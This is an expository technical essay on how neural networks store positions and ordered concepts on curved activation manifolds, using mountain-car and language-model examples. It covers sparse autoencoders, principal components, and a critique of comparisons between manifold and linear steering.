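The mountain car's 0.06 reflects the shape of the curve even though the readout is circular. The behaviour arc is nearly proportional to the activation arc, so the figure in effect measures how well chords correlate with arcs on the same curve. For positions spread evenly over a semicircle, that correlation is 0.99. It falls to 0.63 for a full circle whose two ends touch, and to 0.16 for a curve that goes round the circle twice. The contact between wall and goal therefore can't explain 0.06 if the curve is otherwise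 a simple loop with evenly spaced positions. Either the curve turns back on itself more than once, or many of the anchors sit close to where the two ends meet. Wurgaft and colleagues call the shape a spiral loop, which favours the first explanation.

This is compatible with the linear probe's R² of 0.95, because a single direction can still separate positions whose activations lie close together, as on the helix.

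### Finding the curve without position labels

All of this requires the objects' true positions, which the simulator provides. Video of real objects rarely comes with position labels, and Wurgaft and colleagues note that a method that doesn't need them would make their approach much more widely useful.

The simplest option is to read an angle from the *principal components*, the directions along which the activations vary most. For weekdays and months, the averages formed a near-circle in the first two components, PC₁ and PC₂, so the researchers used the angle

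θ = atan2(PC₂, PC₁)

as the intrinsic coordinate. This was only partly free of labels, since they had used the correct answers to compute the averages. It also requires a curve that goes round once. If the mountain-car curve winds further, different positions share an angle, and even a single loop has a break somewhere that the angle alone can't locate. Principal components can also introduce curves of their own.

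*Diffusion maps*, which Ronald Coifman and Stéphane Lafon described in 2006, use local distances instead. The method connects every pair of activations x and y with a weight such as exp(−‖x − y‖²/ε), which is negligible unless the two are close. A random walk then hops between activations with probabilities proportional to these weights. The new coordinates are the patterns that fade most slowly as the walk proceeds, which are eigenvectors of the matrix of hopping probabilities. On an open curve, the slowest pattern falls steadily from one end to the other, so sorting the activations by it recovers their order. On a closed loop, two patterns fade equally slowly and act as the cosine and sine of an angle.

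The fold is a problem here too. If ε is large enough for the walk to hop from the wall to the goal, the method will return a loop. A smaller ε prevents the hop but needs densely spaced frames everywhere, including the upper slopes. Linking only activations that follow one another in a rollout could help, because the car never jumps from the wall to the goal in one step.

Topological methods test whether the activations form a loop. *Persistent homology* grows a ball around every activation and records the radius at which the balls first enclose a hole and the radius at which they fill it. Holes that survive over a wide range of radii are likely to be real features of the shape. For example, points might be packed densely along a circle of radius 1, except for a gap of 0.2 between the two ends. The balls close the ring at radius 0.1 and fill the hole at radius 1, so the method detects a long-lived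 loop even though the track has two ends. A closed ring would differ only in closing at a smaller radius, half the normal spacing between neighbouring points.

Even a perfect label-free method can't determine which end of the curve corresponds to the left wall, or how distance along the curve converts into distance along the track. It gives only the order of the activations along the curve. A few frames with known positions would settle the direction and give a rough conversion.

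### Sparse autoencoders

In a large network, nobody can list in advance all the quantities whose curves might be worth fitting. Researchers often search for them with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a second network trained to rebuild each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

The directions d, called the SAE's features, are the same for every activation, and the amounts a are zero or positive. Training commonly minimises ‖x − Σ aⱼdⱼ‖² + λ Σ aⱼ, where the second term keeps most of the amounts at zero. Each feature is a single direction, as in the linear representation hypothesis.

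A circle shows why the training objective tends to split a curve among many features. Four directions at right angles are enough to rebuild every point on a circle of radius 1 exactly. A point midway between two of them needs 0.71 of each, for a total of 1.41, while a point lying on a direction needs only 1. The average total is 1.27 with four directions, 1.05 with eight evenly spaced directions, and 1.006 with 24. Each additional direction slightly lowers the penalty on this total, so when an SAE has spare features, the objective favors covering the circle with many features that are each active on a short arc.

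Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, observed this behaviour when they trained SAEs on points from a circle. The loss kept falling until the SAEs were using dozens of features to represent the circle. Michaud and colleagues worried that one common curve could use up features needed for rarer concepts. In a simulation where the most frequent concept was a manifold on which further splitting kept reducing the loss, an SAE with 100 million features learned only 3 million distinct concepts. But when the points' distance from the origin also varied, the SAEs did not split the shape, and the loss levelled off early. The paper leaves open which situation is typical of real networks. The mountain-car encoder's layer normalisation keeps activations at nearly the same distance from the origin, which is closer to the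 case where splitting occurred.

*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) independently supports the result for fixed distances. Dalili and Mahdavi placed a circle, a sphere and a helix in a 64-dimensional space with 5% noise and trained five standard types of SAE with 256 features. Each type spread a single shape over tens to hundreds of nearly parallel features. They also proved that training can continuously lower the sparsity-penalised loss by moving from the few directions that span the shape towards a split solution. Their bounds apply to points at one fixed distance from the origin, so they do not rule out Michaud and colleagues' exception.

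Goodfire's May 2026 post *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In *compact capture*, a small fixed group of features spans the whole manifold. In *shattering*, each place on it has its own feature. In *dilution*, features cover overlapping regions and many are redundant. The underlying paper, *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, tested SAEs on sums of known shapes in 128 dimensions. An SAE with 512 features captured the shapes best when about four features could be active at once. Allowing fewer led to shattering, and allowing many more led to dilution.

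All five types of SAE tested on activations from Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller sibling of the 70B model, gave diluted results. For years, some features followed the last digit, so they were active once every ten years, and others indicated the decade. Goodfire's post shows temperature features that automated labelling described as cold weather at one end of the curve and extreme heat at the other. Labels can also completely hide what the features have in common. For a curve of words that roughly rhyme with "-ore", Goodfire lists 23 features with labels such as words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, and party names in legal opinions.

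An SAE trained on the mountain-car encoder would probably contain features for "car near the left wall" or "car halfway up the right slope", each accurate but none of them a coordinate. To recover the curve, a researcher would have to identify which features belong together. Comparing their directions is unreliable, since features for distant parts of the same curve can point in quite different directions. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* uses the pattern of activity instead, with a model borrowed from the physics of magnets:

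P(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Each sᵢ is +1 if feature i is active and −1 if it is not, and hᵢ accounts for how often the feature is active. The *coupling* Jᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together after accounting for all the others, and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Negative couplings are useful too, because features that cover different parts of the same curve are seldom active together. The method groups strongly coupled features and then examines the shape of the activations in the space each group spans.

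Applied to Llama 3.1 8B, the procedure recovered the known manifolds for temperature, colour and political bias, and found a new one for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. The paper's comparison of couplings with other ways of grouping features used only three features from each of three concepts. The paper describes the procedure as a workaround, because features that respond to several unrelated things blur the couplings. A folded curve could add another difficulty, since a feature active near the left wall might also be active near the goal.

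The alternative is to build groups into the autoencoder from the start. Dalili and Mahdavi replace single directions with small subspaces that are each active or inactive as a whole, and one subspace covered each of their three test shapes. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026) applies a related method, *block-sparse featurizers*, to image models, and Goodfire reports that these recover toy manifolds much more faithfully than an ordinary SAE. For a position code, most of the fitting would remain after finding the right subspace. A flat subspace contains the curve, but the researcher still has to order the activations along the curve and decide whether its ends meet.

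## Why a single coordinate ends up on a curve

The mountain-car encoder stores position on a looping curve, even though position is a single number and a straight line would be enough. Language models also use curves for years, months and other ordered concepts. There are at least four possible explanations: the images, the statistics of the data, the need to tell many positions apart, and the architecture. All four could be true at once, but they differ in which changes to the network or its data should straighten the curve.

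### Pictures of a moving object already form a curve

Consider frames that show a small object on a blank background. Subtracting the hills and sky from a mountain-car frame leaves roughly such a picture. Let x(p) be the list of pixel values when the object is at position p. If the object keeps its size and brightness, the squares of these values add up to the same total everywhere, and we can choose units in which this total, the energy of the image, is 1. The squared distance between two frames is then

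‖x(p) − x(q)‖² = ‖x(p)‖² + ‖x(q)‖² − 2 x(p)·x(q) = 2 − 2k(p − q)

where k is the *overlap*, found by multiplying the two frames pixel by pixel and adding up. It is 1 when the positions coincide and 0 when the two images of the object have no pixel in common.

If the object is placed at three positions far enough apart that its images don't overlap, each pair of frames is √2 apart, so the three frames form an equilateral triangle. They can't lie on a line, because then the longest distance would equal the sum of the other two. If the track has room for ten positions without overlap, the ten frames are all √2 apart, and ten equidistant points need nine dimensions, even though only one number, the object's position, changes from frame to frame.

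The path also bends at close range. For a hard-edged rectangular object, the overlap falls in proportion to the distance moved. Shifting the object by half its width moves the frame by 1, and shifting it by the same amount again moves the frame by another 1, but the first and last frames are only √2 apart, so the path has turned through a right angle. Blurring the object smooths these corners. For a small shift d, the overlap is then about 1 − βd², where β is larger for smaller or sharper objects, and the frame moves by about √(2β) × d. The path keeps getting longer as the object travels, but the straight-line distance between its ends stops growing at √2.

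*The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley, 2025) proves a general version of this result. The proof assumes that each value of a feature has its own representation of length 1, and that the cosine of the angle between two nearby representations falls smoothly as the squared distance between the values grows. Arc length along the curve is then proportional to distance between the values, however the cosine behaves for values that are far apart.

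An encoder keeps the curvature of its input unless its layers remove it. The layers could remove it, since position can be read linearly from the pixels, but predicting the next frame doesn't require them to. If the images are the main cause, the curve should already be present in the raw pixels and in the output of an untrained encoder, and it should flatten if researchers retrain the network with a wider or blurrier car. The images can't be the whole explanation, though, because all non-overlapping positions are equally far apart in pixel space, but the mountain-car encoder puts the left wall next to the goal. Language models also produce similar curves without any images.

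### Similarity that depends only on separation

The overlap k depends only on the distance between two positions. This property, called *translation symmetry*, is enough to determine the principal components, whether the data are images or text.

Suppose that n evenly spaced positions form a ring, like the hours on a clock. Let c(d) be the dot product of the activations for two positions d steps apart. The principal components come from the eigenvectors of the n × n table of these products, which are patterns that the table rescales without changing their shape. As a candidate, take the wave cos(2πmj/n), which completes m cycles as j goes once round the ring. Multiplying the table by this wave gives, at position j,

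Σ_d c(d) cos(2πm(j + d)/n)

= cos(2πmj/n) Σ_d c(d) cos(2πmd/n) − sin(2πmj/n) Σ_d c(d) sin(2πmd/n)

The last sum is zero, because c(d) and c(−d) are equal while the sine changes sign. This leaves the original wave multiplied by

λ_m = Σ_d c(d) cos(2πmd/n)

The wave is therefore an eigenvector. The sine wave with m cycles has the same λ_m, so for m between 1 and n/2 the components come in pairs. (The case m = 0 is the average activation, which principal component analysis subtracts.) In each pair, position j has the coordinates

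√(2λ_m/n) × (cos(2πmj/n), sin(2πmj/n))

As j goes once round the ring, these coordinates go round a circle m times. If similarity fades gradually with distance, λ₁ is usually the largest, so a plot of the first two components shows a circle. The later pairs add ripples to the circle. *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems* (Park, 2024) reports a similar connection between principal components and Fourier waves in models from physics.

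Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, applied the argument to text. How often two months appear near each other depends mainly on the interval between them. Karkada and colleagues studied word-embedding models, which learn a list of numbers for each word purely from such co-occurrences, and proved that words on a symmetric ring take the coordinates above. If similarity decays exponentially, a wave of frequency k has the amplitude

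a = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k²))

where σ is the decay length and one trip round the ring has length 2. Slower waves are therefore larger. For σ = 1, the first pair accounts for 59% of the variance and the second for 16%.

This derivation fails on an interval because positions near an end have neighbours on only one side, so the sum over d covers a different range for each j. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for exponentially decaying similarity. The components are still sines and cosines, but they no longer complete a whole number of cycles or come in pairs of equal amplitude. When similarity extends across much of the interval, the largest component is a little over half a cycle of a sine, with opposite signs at the two ends. The next is about one cycle of a cosine, with equal values at the ends. Plotting one against the other gives an open arch.

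These predictions matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations inside a large language model, where months formed a closed loop and historical years an open curve. When Karkada and colleagues deleted every co-occurrence of one month with another from the statistics and trained 1,000-dimensional word embeddings, the months still formed a circle. This is because words like "ski" and "beach" appear more often with some months than with others, so they carry information about the season.

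The theory also explains how a linear probe can predict position well from a curved code. A weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight ramp, and Karkada and colleagues prove that the error shrinks as the probe uses more components. For evenly spaced positions on a ring cut open at one point, the first pair of waves gives an R² of 0.61, and ten pairs give 0.94. On an interval, half a cycle of a sine alone gives an R² of 0.986, the same as the semicircle code.

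The symmetry may hold on a different scale from the one a researcher would choose. Modell and colleagues found that GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, represents the years of the twentieth century along a curve in almost perfect order, with a rank correlation above 0.99. But distances along the curve were not proportional to the number of years between dates, because recent years were further apart. When the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), arc length correlated at 0.99 with distance on the new scale. They chose this scale after seeing the mismatch, so the second correlation describes the curve and does not confirm a prediction.

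The symmetry can only be approximate in mountain car, because the track has two ends and the force of gravity along it varies. An object moving around a featureless ring would be a cleaner test. The components of its position code should be pure waves that come in equal pairs, and adding a hill or a landmark should make the two components in a pair unequal.

### Telling many positions apart

Symmetry determines the shape of the waves, but the network must also have room to represent them. It would quickly run out of axes if it used a separate one for each position. To place every position along a single line, it would have to either make the line very long or put the positions very close together.

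Suppose a network has to distinguish 150 positions on a ring using activations of length 1. On a single circle, neighbours are 2π/150, or 0.042, apart. A code could instead combine a slow circle with one that turns five times as fast:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ) / √2

Each activation still has length 1, but neighbours are now √13, or about 3.6, times as far apart. But some distant positions also become more similar. The activations for two positions an angle Δ apart have a similarity of (cos Δ + cos 5Δ)/2, which falls below zero as Δ increases and then rises to about 0.65 at a fifth of a turn.

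Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, found this kind of code in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They studied how the model predicts line breaks in text wrapped at a fixed width. This requires the number of characters in the current line, but the model's input consists of tokens, which are pieces of text that vary in length and carry no character counts. The researchers rewrapped a collection of prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, the model gave the correct breaks a high probability at every width.

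Gurnee and colleagues averaged the layer 2 activations for each character count from 1 to 150 and computed the principal components of the averages. Six components captured 95% of the variance. In the first three, the averages formed something like a helix, and in the next three a more complicated twist. A linear probe after layer 1 had recovered the count with an R² of 0.985, which could easily suggest a straight line. As in the four-number example, similarity fell below zero as two counts moved apart and later rose again, a pattern the researchers call *ringing*.

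Two experiments showed that limiting the number of dimensions can cause ringing. The first started with vectors arranged around a circle in 150 dimensions, each similar to its neighbours and orthogonal to the rest. Projecting these vectors onto the best five dimensions produced ripples. The second simulated 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its six nearest neighbours on either side and repelled all the others. This also produced ripples.

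Two interventions tested whether the model uses these dimensions. Gurnee and colleagues first set the activation to zero within the character-count subspace at one early layer. This greatly increased the prediction error when the next token was a line break, but had little effect on other tokens. They then took a prompt whose last line contained 42 characters and whose next word, "aluminum", was too long to fit. At three early layers and for the last two tokens, they replaced the activation a by

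a − μ_original + μ_c

where μ_original is the average activation for the true count and μ_c the average for a new count c. The choice of c changed whether the model broke the line, and the edit worked even when they confined it to six dimensions. These results are good evidence that the model uses the count. They say less about the bends, because the edit moves directly from one average to another and would work for a straight code too.

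The extra dimensions seem to help the model compare the count with the line width. Each quantity has its own curve, and an *attention head* rotates one curve relative to the other. An attention head is a component that compares tokens through dot products of transformed activations. After the rotation, a count lines up with a width slightly greater than itself, and the highest similarity between the curves rises from about 0.25 to nearly 1. Other heads use different offsets, so the heads together indicate how many characters remain. If each quantity were a single number, a linear map could only rescale or shift it, and the product of the two numbers would not peak when they were nearly equal.

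Modell and colleagues make a related argument about what later layers can compute. A weighted sum can recover a position z from a simple arc, but also recovering z² or a sinusoidal function of z may require a curve in more dimensions. In mountain car, the effect of gravity depends on cos(3 × position). An encoder that stored this quantity along one of its directions would make prediction easier, so the physics might partly determine the curve's shape. If so, retraining the model with a differently shaped valley should make the curve bend in different places, even if the car looks the same.

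If limited room causes the curve, a code should use fewer dimensions when it has fewer values to separate. Claude 3.5 Haiku's code for the characters remaining in a line fits this prediction, since two components captured 92% of the variance for values below 40. Lack of room is probably a weaker cause in mountain car, where the encoder has 64 numbers to represent only one moving object, though predicting small movements still requires precision.

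### Activations of fixed length

A long straight code is even less useful in a network that normalises its activations. Gurnee and colleagues point out that a ray, however long, covers at most half a turn when projected onto a sphere. The mountain-car encoder's layer normalisation also puts activations on a sphere. It scales the 64 numbers so that their squares average 1, which gives every activation a length of √64 = 8, before a learned gain and bias rescale and shift each entry separately.

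All positions then lie on a sphere of radius 8. Since a straight line meets a sphere in at most two points, no three distinct activations can lie on one line. If two activations are separated by an angle φ, the midpoint of their chord has length

8 cos(φ/2)

For orthogonal activations, this length is about 5.7, which the normalised encoder output never has. This is inferred from the published architecture, not measured in the trained network. The learned gain stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid and the bias shifts it, but a line still meets the ellipsoid in at most two points unless some gains are zero.

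The argument rules out a perfectly straight code, but not a nearly straight one. An arc covering 20° departs from its chord by only 1.5% of the radius. If the encoder stored position on a straight line before normalisation, normalisation alone would turn that line into a single arc in one plane, covering less than half a circle. The mountain-car curve seems to turn back on itself more than once, so much of its bending probably has another cause. Fitting the curve both just before and just after normalisation, or retraining the model without normalisation, could show how much.

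### Arches from almost any smooth sequence

Much of the evidence for these curves comes from plots of principal components, which show arches and loops for many kinds of data. *Horseshoes in multidimensional scaling and local kernel methods* (Diaconis, Goel and Holmes, 2008) applied multidimensional scaling to 669 votes by 401 members of the US House of Representatives in 2005. The members formed two horseshoes, roughly one for each party.

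To explain this, Diaconis and colleagues modelled legislators as evenly spaced points on a straight line from left to right. With exact distances, classical scaling recovers the line. They then replaced each distance d by 1 − exp(−d), which grows more slowly for distant pairs. This produced a horseshoe, whose two coordinates, apart from their amplitudes and a constant, are

sin(3.67(x − ½)) and cos(6.39(x − ½))

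where x runs from 0 to 1. Karkada and colleagues' formula for an interval gives exactly these frequencies if we set σ = 2 and adjust for the length of the interval. What statisticians have long treated as an artefact is therefore mathematically the same as the symmetry explanation.

Whether the arch is an artefact depends on what the distances mean. In the voting model, ideology is a straight line, and the choice of distance measure bends it. For a neural network, the distances between activations are what we want to study. Principal component analysis rotates the activations and discards some dimensions, but it can't bend a line, so if noiseless activations form an arch, the code itself is curved. The arch alone is still poor evidence that the network learned a special shape for some purpose, because many smooth codes would produce it.

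Noise can also produce arches. In *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (2023), Dyer and Kording discuss a paper by Shinn from the same year on "phantom oscillations", the oscillating principal components that arise when signals are smooth or are shifted copies of one another, even if the underlying process does not oscillate. Even a random walk in a space with many dimensions, where each activation is the previous one plus a small independent step, has waves as its principal components, with about 61% of the variance in the first and 15% in the second. Smoothing a sequence of noisy averages can have a similar effect.

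To check for real curvature, we can measure angles in the full activation space instead of relying on a plot. For three positions in order along the track, the angle at the middle activation is 180° if the code is straight and 60° for images that don't overlap. Unfortunately, independent noise also gives about 60°, because random vectors in a high-dimensional space are roughly equidistant. We can remove this bias by dividing the episodes into two halves and computing separate averages, μ and μ′, for each position. The estimate of the squared distance between positions p and q is then

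(μ_p − μ_q) · (μ′_p − μ′_q)

Errors in the two halves are independent, so they cancel on average, while a real separation appears in both. If the angles computed from these distances are still well below 180°, the curve is not just noise.

The controls used for probes also work for curves. Shuffling the position labels shows how much of an arch the averaging and smoothing create by themselves. Running the same analysis on raw pixels and on an untrained encoder shows how much curvature was there before training. For text, Karkada and colleagues' theory allows a stricter test, because in it word co-occurrences determine the amplitude and frequency of every component. A match on all of these is much less likely to occur by chance than an arch.

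Nearest-neighbour graphs avoid principal components. To establish the order of the years, Modell and colleagues linked each activation to its closest neighbours and measured distance along the links. They warn that a single false link between distant parts of the curve can cause very large errors, and that researchers often have to prune the graph by hand. They also found that two-dimensional plots can hide curvature. Weekdays and months in Mistral 7B, another language model, had looked like simple circles in two dimensions, but the curves also rise and fall along a third component.

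Even a curve that passes all these tests might have bends that have no effect on later layers. To find out, a researcher has to compare manifold steering with linear steering between the same end points.

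## Moving an object by editing the activations

To test whether the bends in a position curve matter to the rest of the network, a researcher can overwrite an activation while the network runs. In the mountain-car model, the researcher replaces the encoder's output z with an edited activation z′, passes it to the recurrent layer with an action, and checks the image the decoder draws. If the later layers use the curve as a record of position, moving z′ along it should move the car in that image.

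### Straight-line edits

The simplest way to steer is to add a *difference vector*. The researcher averages the activations of frames with the car near position A, does the same for position B, and subtracts:

v = μ_B − μ_A

z′ = z + kv

With k = 1, an activation at the average for A moves to the average for B, and with k = ½ it moves halfway there. The edit only adds to the activation, so it preserves whatever distinguished this frame from the average for A.

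On a curved code, the effect of this vector depends on the starting point. In the semicircle code, (cos πs, sin πs), the vector that moves the object from s = 0 to s = ½ is (−1, 1). Adding it again, with the object now at (0, 1), gives (−1, 2). This is 2 away from the activation for s = 1, which is (−1, 0), and 1.24 away from the nearest point on the semicircle.

Another method steps along the direction of a linear probe. If the probe estimates position as w·z + b, the smallest edit that raises the estimate by Δ is

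z′ = z + (Δ/‖w‖²) w

This direction can differ a lot from the difference vector, because a good probe has to cancel out everything except position. Suppose a network stores a position s and an unrelated quantity u, such as scene brightness, as the two activations (s + u, u). The probe w = (1, −1) reads s by subtracting the second activation from the first. But moving along w to raise s by 1 gives (s + u + ½, u − ½), which also lowers u by ½. If both groups of frames have the same average brightness, the difference vector points along (1, 0), so adding it leaves u unchanged.

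But if u tends to rise by 0.8 whenever s rises by 1, the difference vector becomes (1.8, 0.8) and raises the brightness by 0.8, a larger side effect than the probe's. Which method has the smaller side effect therefore depends on how the quantities vary together in the recorded frames.

A researcher can also replace the activation outright with a point on the chord:

z′(t) = (1 − t) μ_A + t μ_B

As t goes from 0 to 1, the activation moves from one average to the other. If a frame's activation starts at the average for A, this gives the same result as adding the difference vector. For any other frame, replacing the activation discards details that adding the vector would keep.

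### Edits that follow the curve or the outputs

Manifold steering interpolates the intrinsic coordinate instead of the activation. With γ(p) for the point on the fitted curve at position p, the edit is

z′(t) = γ((1 − t) p_A + t p_B)

The researcher finds where each end lies on the curve, divides the interval between the two positions into equal steps, and evaluates the spline at each step. This gives nearly the same activations as the chord at t = 0 and t = 1, but different ones in between. Someone who only wants the car at B, and has frames of it there, therefore gains little from the curve. The curve also needs labelled frames all along the route, while the chord needs them only at its two ends.

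*Pullback* steering starts from the outputs. The researcher chooses a sequence of desired outputs q₀, q₁, …, q_K and searches for activations v₀, v₁, …, v_K that produce them, by minimising

Σₖ ‖√F(vₖ) − √qₖ‖²

where F(v) is the network's output distribution when v replaces its activation. The square roots put the comparison in Hellinger distance. An optimiser usually starts from the chord and adjusts the activations until the outputs match. The sum does not mention the fitted activation curve, so if the resulting path lies on the curve anyway, that should be evidence that the outputs depend on it.

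### Three rules for measuring distance

Wurgaft and colleagues treat the choice between chord, curve and pullback as a choice of how to measure distance. Under each rule, the steering path is the shortest route between two activations. The flat rule measures distance the same way everywhere and in every direction, so the shortest route is a straight line. The density rule counts a step as shorter among activations that ordinary inputs produce and longer elsewhere. The pullback rule measures a step by how much it changes the network's output, wherever in activation space the step happens.

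In each case the length of a path z(t) is

∫₀¹ √( ż(t)ᵀ G ż(t) ) dt

where ż(t) is the speed and direction of travel and G is a table that sets the price of a small step. The rules differ only in G:

flat: G = I

density: G(z) = I / (a e^(−E(z)) + b)

pullback: G(z) = J(z)ᵀ g J(z) + εI

I is the identity matrix. The *energy* E(z) is low where activations are common and high where they are rare, so e^(−E(z)) is large on the curve and close to zero far from it. The positive constants a and b set how much more steps off the curve are penalized than steps along it. J(z) lists how fast each output changes with each activation entry, and g measures distance between outputs. The small constant ε gives a minimal penalty to steps that do not affect the output.

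To apply the density rule to the semicircle, suppose e^(−E) is 1 on the curve and 0 everywhere else. The rule then multiplies distances by 1/√(a + b) on the curve and by 1/√b off it, so the arc has a weighted length of π/√(a + b) and the chord has one of 2/√b. The arc is shorter by this measure if a is more than about 1.47 times b. At smaller ratios, the shortest path still cuts through the empty middle.

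In practice, Wurgaft and colleagues steered along splines instead of estimating an energy for every activation. They treat the two methods as equivalent, but for the mountain car they can disagree. The activations for the left wall and the goal are close together, so the lowest-energy path between them under the density rule is a short one across the gap, which would make the car jump over the valley. The spline takes the car through the valley because the researchers supplied the car's position as the coordinate.

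The pullback rule can also fail, because it can lead back to the curve of natural activations only if the decoder's outputs depend on how far an activation lies from that curve. Suppose a decoder draws the object at the angle of a two-number activation and ignores its distance from the origin. Every semicircle around the origin then gives the same sequence of pictures, and the ε term favours the smallest one because it is shortest.

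### Steering the car from −0.4 to 0.4

For the mountain-car test, Wurgaft and colleagues steered the encoder's activation from position −0.4 to position 0.4 in 20 waypoints. The car starts just to the right of the valley floor and finishes a little below the flag, after climbing about 93% of the hill's height. Neighbouring waypoints are about 0.04 apart, and the car can move up to 0.07 in one time step. But each waypoint is a separate edit, so the 20 pictures are not a rollout. Running the model forward after an edit is a different test.

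The decoded pictures show the car climbing smoothly through the positions in between when the activations follow the curve. If they follow the chord instead, the car blurs or seems to be in more than one place, then jumps to the end point. Goodfire describes large "voids" in activation space that the model can't handle, and says some straight paths pass through activations for another position, making the car jump there.

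The decoder that only responds to angle reproduces the jump. Along the chord of the semicircle from (1, 0) to (−1, 0), the activation points right until the midpoint and left after it, so the decoder draws the object first at s = 0 and then at s = 1. Each picture looks normal, but the object never appears at any position in between. A decoder that mixes pictures in proportion to how close their activations are to the current one would produce a blur in the middle. The mountain-car pictures seem to combine both effects.

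This pair of positions is a hard test for steering along a straight line. The curve nearly closes where its two ends, −1.2 and 0.4, come together. Since −0.4 is exactly midway between them, the start and end of the steering run are about half the loop apart if the positions are evenly spaced along it. A shorter move up the slope would presumably look better. Wurgaft and colleagues illustrate only one pair and give no score for the sharpness of the pictures or the location of the car in them, so we don't know how much better other pairs would do.

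They report that the distribution over positions spreads out more along the chord. But this distribution comes from the softmax readout, and it spreads out whenever an activation is far from the fitted curve, regardless of what the decoder does.

### What the published pictures can show

The pictures themselves need a closer look, because Goodfire's online demonstration does not use the decoder to make them. Its caption explains that each displayed frame is a softmax blend of the 20 nearest neighbours, meaning the recorded frames whose activations lie closest to the edited one. The blend presumably has the form

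picture = Σᵢ ωᵢ xᵢ, with ωᵢ ∝ exp(−‖z′ − zᵢ‖ / T)

where xᵢ is a recorded frame, zᵢ is its activation, and the temperature T sets how quickly the weights fall with distance. By default the car runs from −0.50 to 0.40, slightly further than in the paper, and users can choose the spline, the straight line or the direction of a linear probe.

On the curve, the 20 nearest activations mostly come from frames with the car in almost the same place, so a blend of those frames has to look sharp. In the middle of a chord, the nearest activations may come from frames with the car in quite different places, in which case the blend shows several faint cars. An untrained encoder whose activations happened to form a smooth curve would give the same result, and so would a world model with a broken decoder. The demonstration shows where the recorded activations lie, but it doesn't test what the later layers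 do with an edit.

Wurgaft and colleagues, however, describe the paper's pictures as decoded frames, which would be evidence about the later layers. But the decoder outputs only a change to an existing frame, dec(hₜ), and they do not say which frame they added it to.

The answer matters because, in training, the decoder only had to erase the car and redraw it a short distance away. If a frame shows the whole track, one unit of position takes up about 71 pixels, so the car can move at most 5 pixels in a time step, while the steering run covers 57. Suppose the researchers kept the starting frame, with the car at −0.4, and edited the activation to 0.4. A decoder that relied on the edited activation would try to erase a car near 0.4, where there isn't one, and redraw it nearby, so the original car would remain visible at −0.4. The recurrent memory might still hold the old position and help the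 decoder erase the original car, but the paper doesn't specify what the memory contains either.

Alternatively, they might have added the change to a recorded frame with the car already at the waypoint. The car would then climb smoothly even if the decoder's output were zero everywhere, because the recorded frames would already show it climbing. They might also have trained a separate decoder to draw whole frames from encoder activations. Its pictures would show what information an edited activation contains, but they would not be predictions by the world model.

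One could avoid the problem by looking at dec(hₜ) without adding it to a frame. For a moving car, this output should contain a patch that erases the car and an adjacent patch that redraws it. If the encoder's activation controls the car's position, both patches should move up the hill as the activation moves along the curve. With the recurrent memory held fixed, repeating the measurement for points on the chord would compare the two methods directly.

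### Recovering the curve from the outputs

The appendix reports a pullback experiment for the mountain car, with 30 pairs of end points and 30 steps per path. The optimiser started from the chord and was free to change every activation, including those at the two ends. Averaged over steps and pairs, the distances to the fitted curve were:

| Path | Mean distance to the fitted curve |
|---|---|
| Straight chord | 2.22 |
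| Pullback | 0.29 |
| Manifold steering | 0.20 |

For scale, the encoder's activations have a length of about 8 before any learned rescaling. The pullback path closed about 95% of the gap between the chord and the manifold path, and it was closer to the curve than the chord was for all 30 pairs. Most of the remaining error came from pairs with one end at the left wall, where the curve bends more tightly. The 0.20 for manifold steering is puzzling because a path on the curve should be at distance zero. Perhaps the researchers measured the distance to a finite set of points on the curve, but they don't explain the figure.

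This looks like strong support for the curve until one considers what "output" means here. The output is again the softmax F, which depends only on the distances from an activation to 128 points μ_b on the fitted curve. Taking logarithms of two of its probabilities gives

log F_b(z) − log F_c(z) = (‖z − μ_c‖ − ‖z − μ_b‖) / τ

Each pair of probabilities therefore shows how much closer the activation z is to one known point than to another. Navigation systems can locate a ship from differences in its distances to known radio stations, and the same calculation locates z from its output distribution. Wurgaft and colleagues chose 128 points so that the solution would be locally unique.

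The targets in this experiment were the outputs of activations on the curve, or averages of such outputs. Because these outputs almost determine the activation, an optimiser that matches them has to return to the curve, whether or not the rest of the world model uses it. The researchers also varied how strongly the target outputs had to stay natural. When they dropped this requirement, the targets moved away from the natural outputs and the recovered activations moved off the curve. An invertible readout should behave this way, and the result confirms that the optimisation worked. A test of the world model itself would have to match the decoder's pictures.

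### The language-model results and their baseline

The language-model half of the paper doesn't have this problem, since the outputs come from the model's own later layers. Wurgaft and colleagues edited layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B in 50 steps, for up to 50 pairs of weekdays, months, letters or ages, and averaged the results over 16 prompts. Along the activation curve, probability moved steadily from each value to its neighbour, whereas along the chord it jumped between values that are not adjacent. Near the middle of the chord, words unrelated to the task sometimes became more likely than any single weekday or month. The researchers scored each path by adding up the distances, at each step, between the outputs and the nearest point on a curve fitted to the model's natural outputs. The totals for the activation curve and the chord were 0.34 and 0.93 for weekdays, 0.36 and 1.09 for months, 2.42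 and 6.95 for letters, and 5.21 and 13.49 for ages. On average, the chord's total was 2.8 times the curve's. Pullback paths also resembled the activation curve more closely than chords did, with an R² of 0.47 to 0.78 against 0.23 to 0.42.

However, the two methods changed different amounts of the activation. For manifold steering, the researchers changed only the 64 leading principal components of Llama 3.1 8B's 4,096-dimensional activation and left the rest as the prompt produced it. For linear steering, they replaced the whole activation with a point between two average activations. This removed everything specific to the prompt, which may have caused some of the unnatural outputs. Adding a steering vector, as is usual, would have kept that information.

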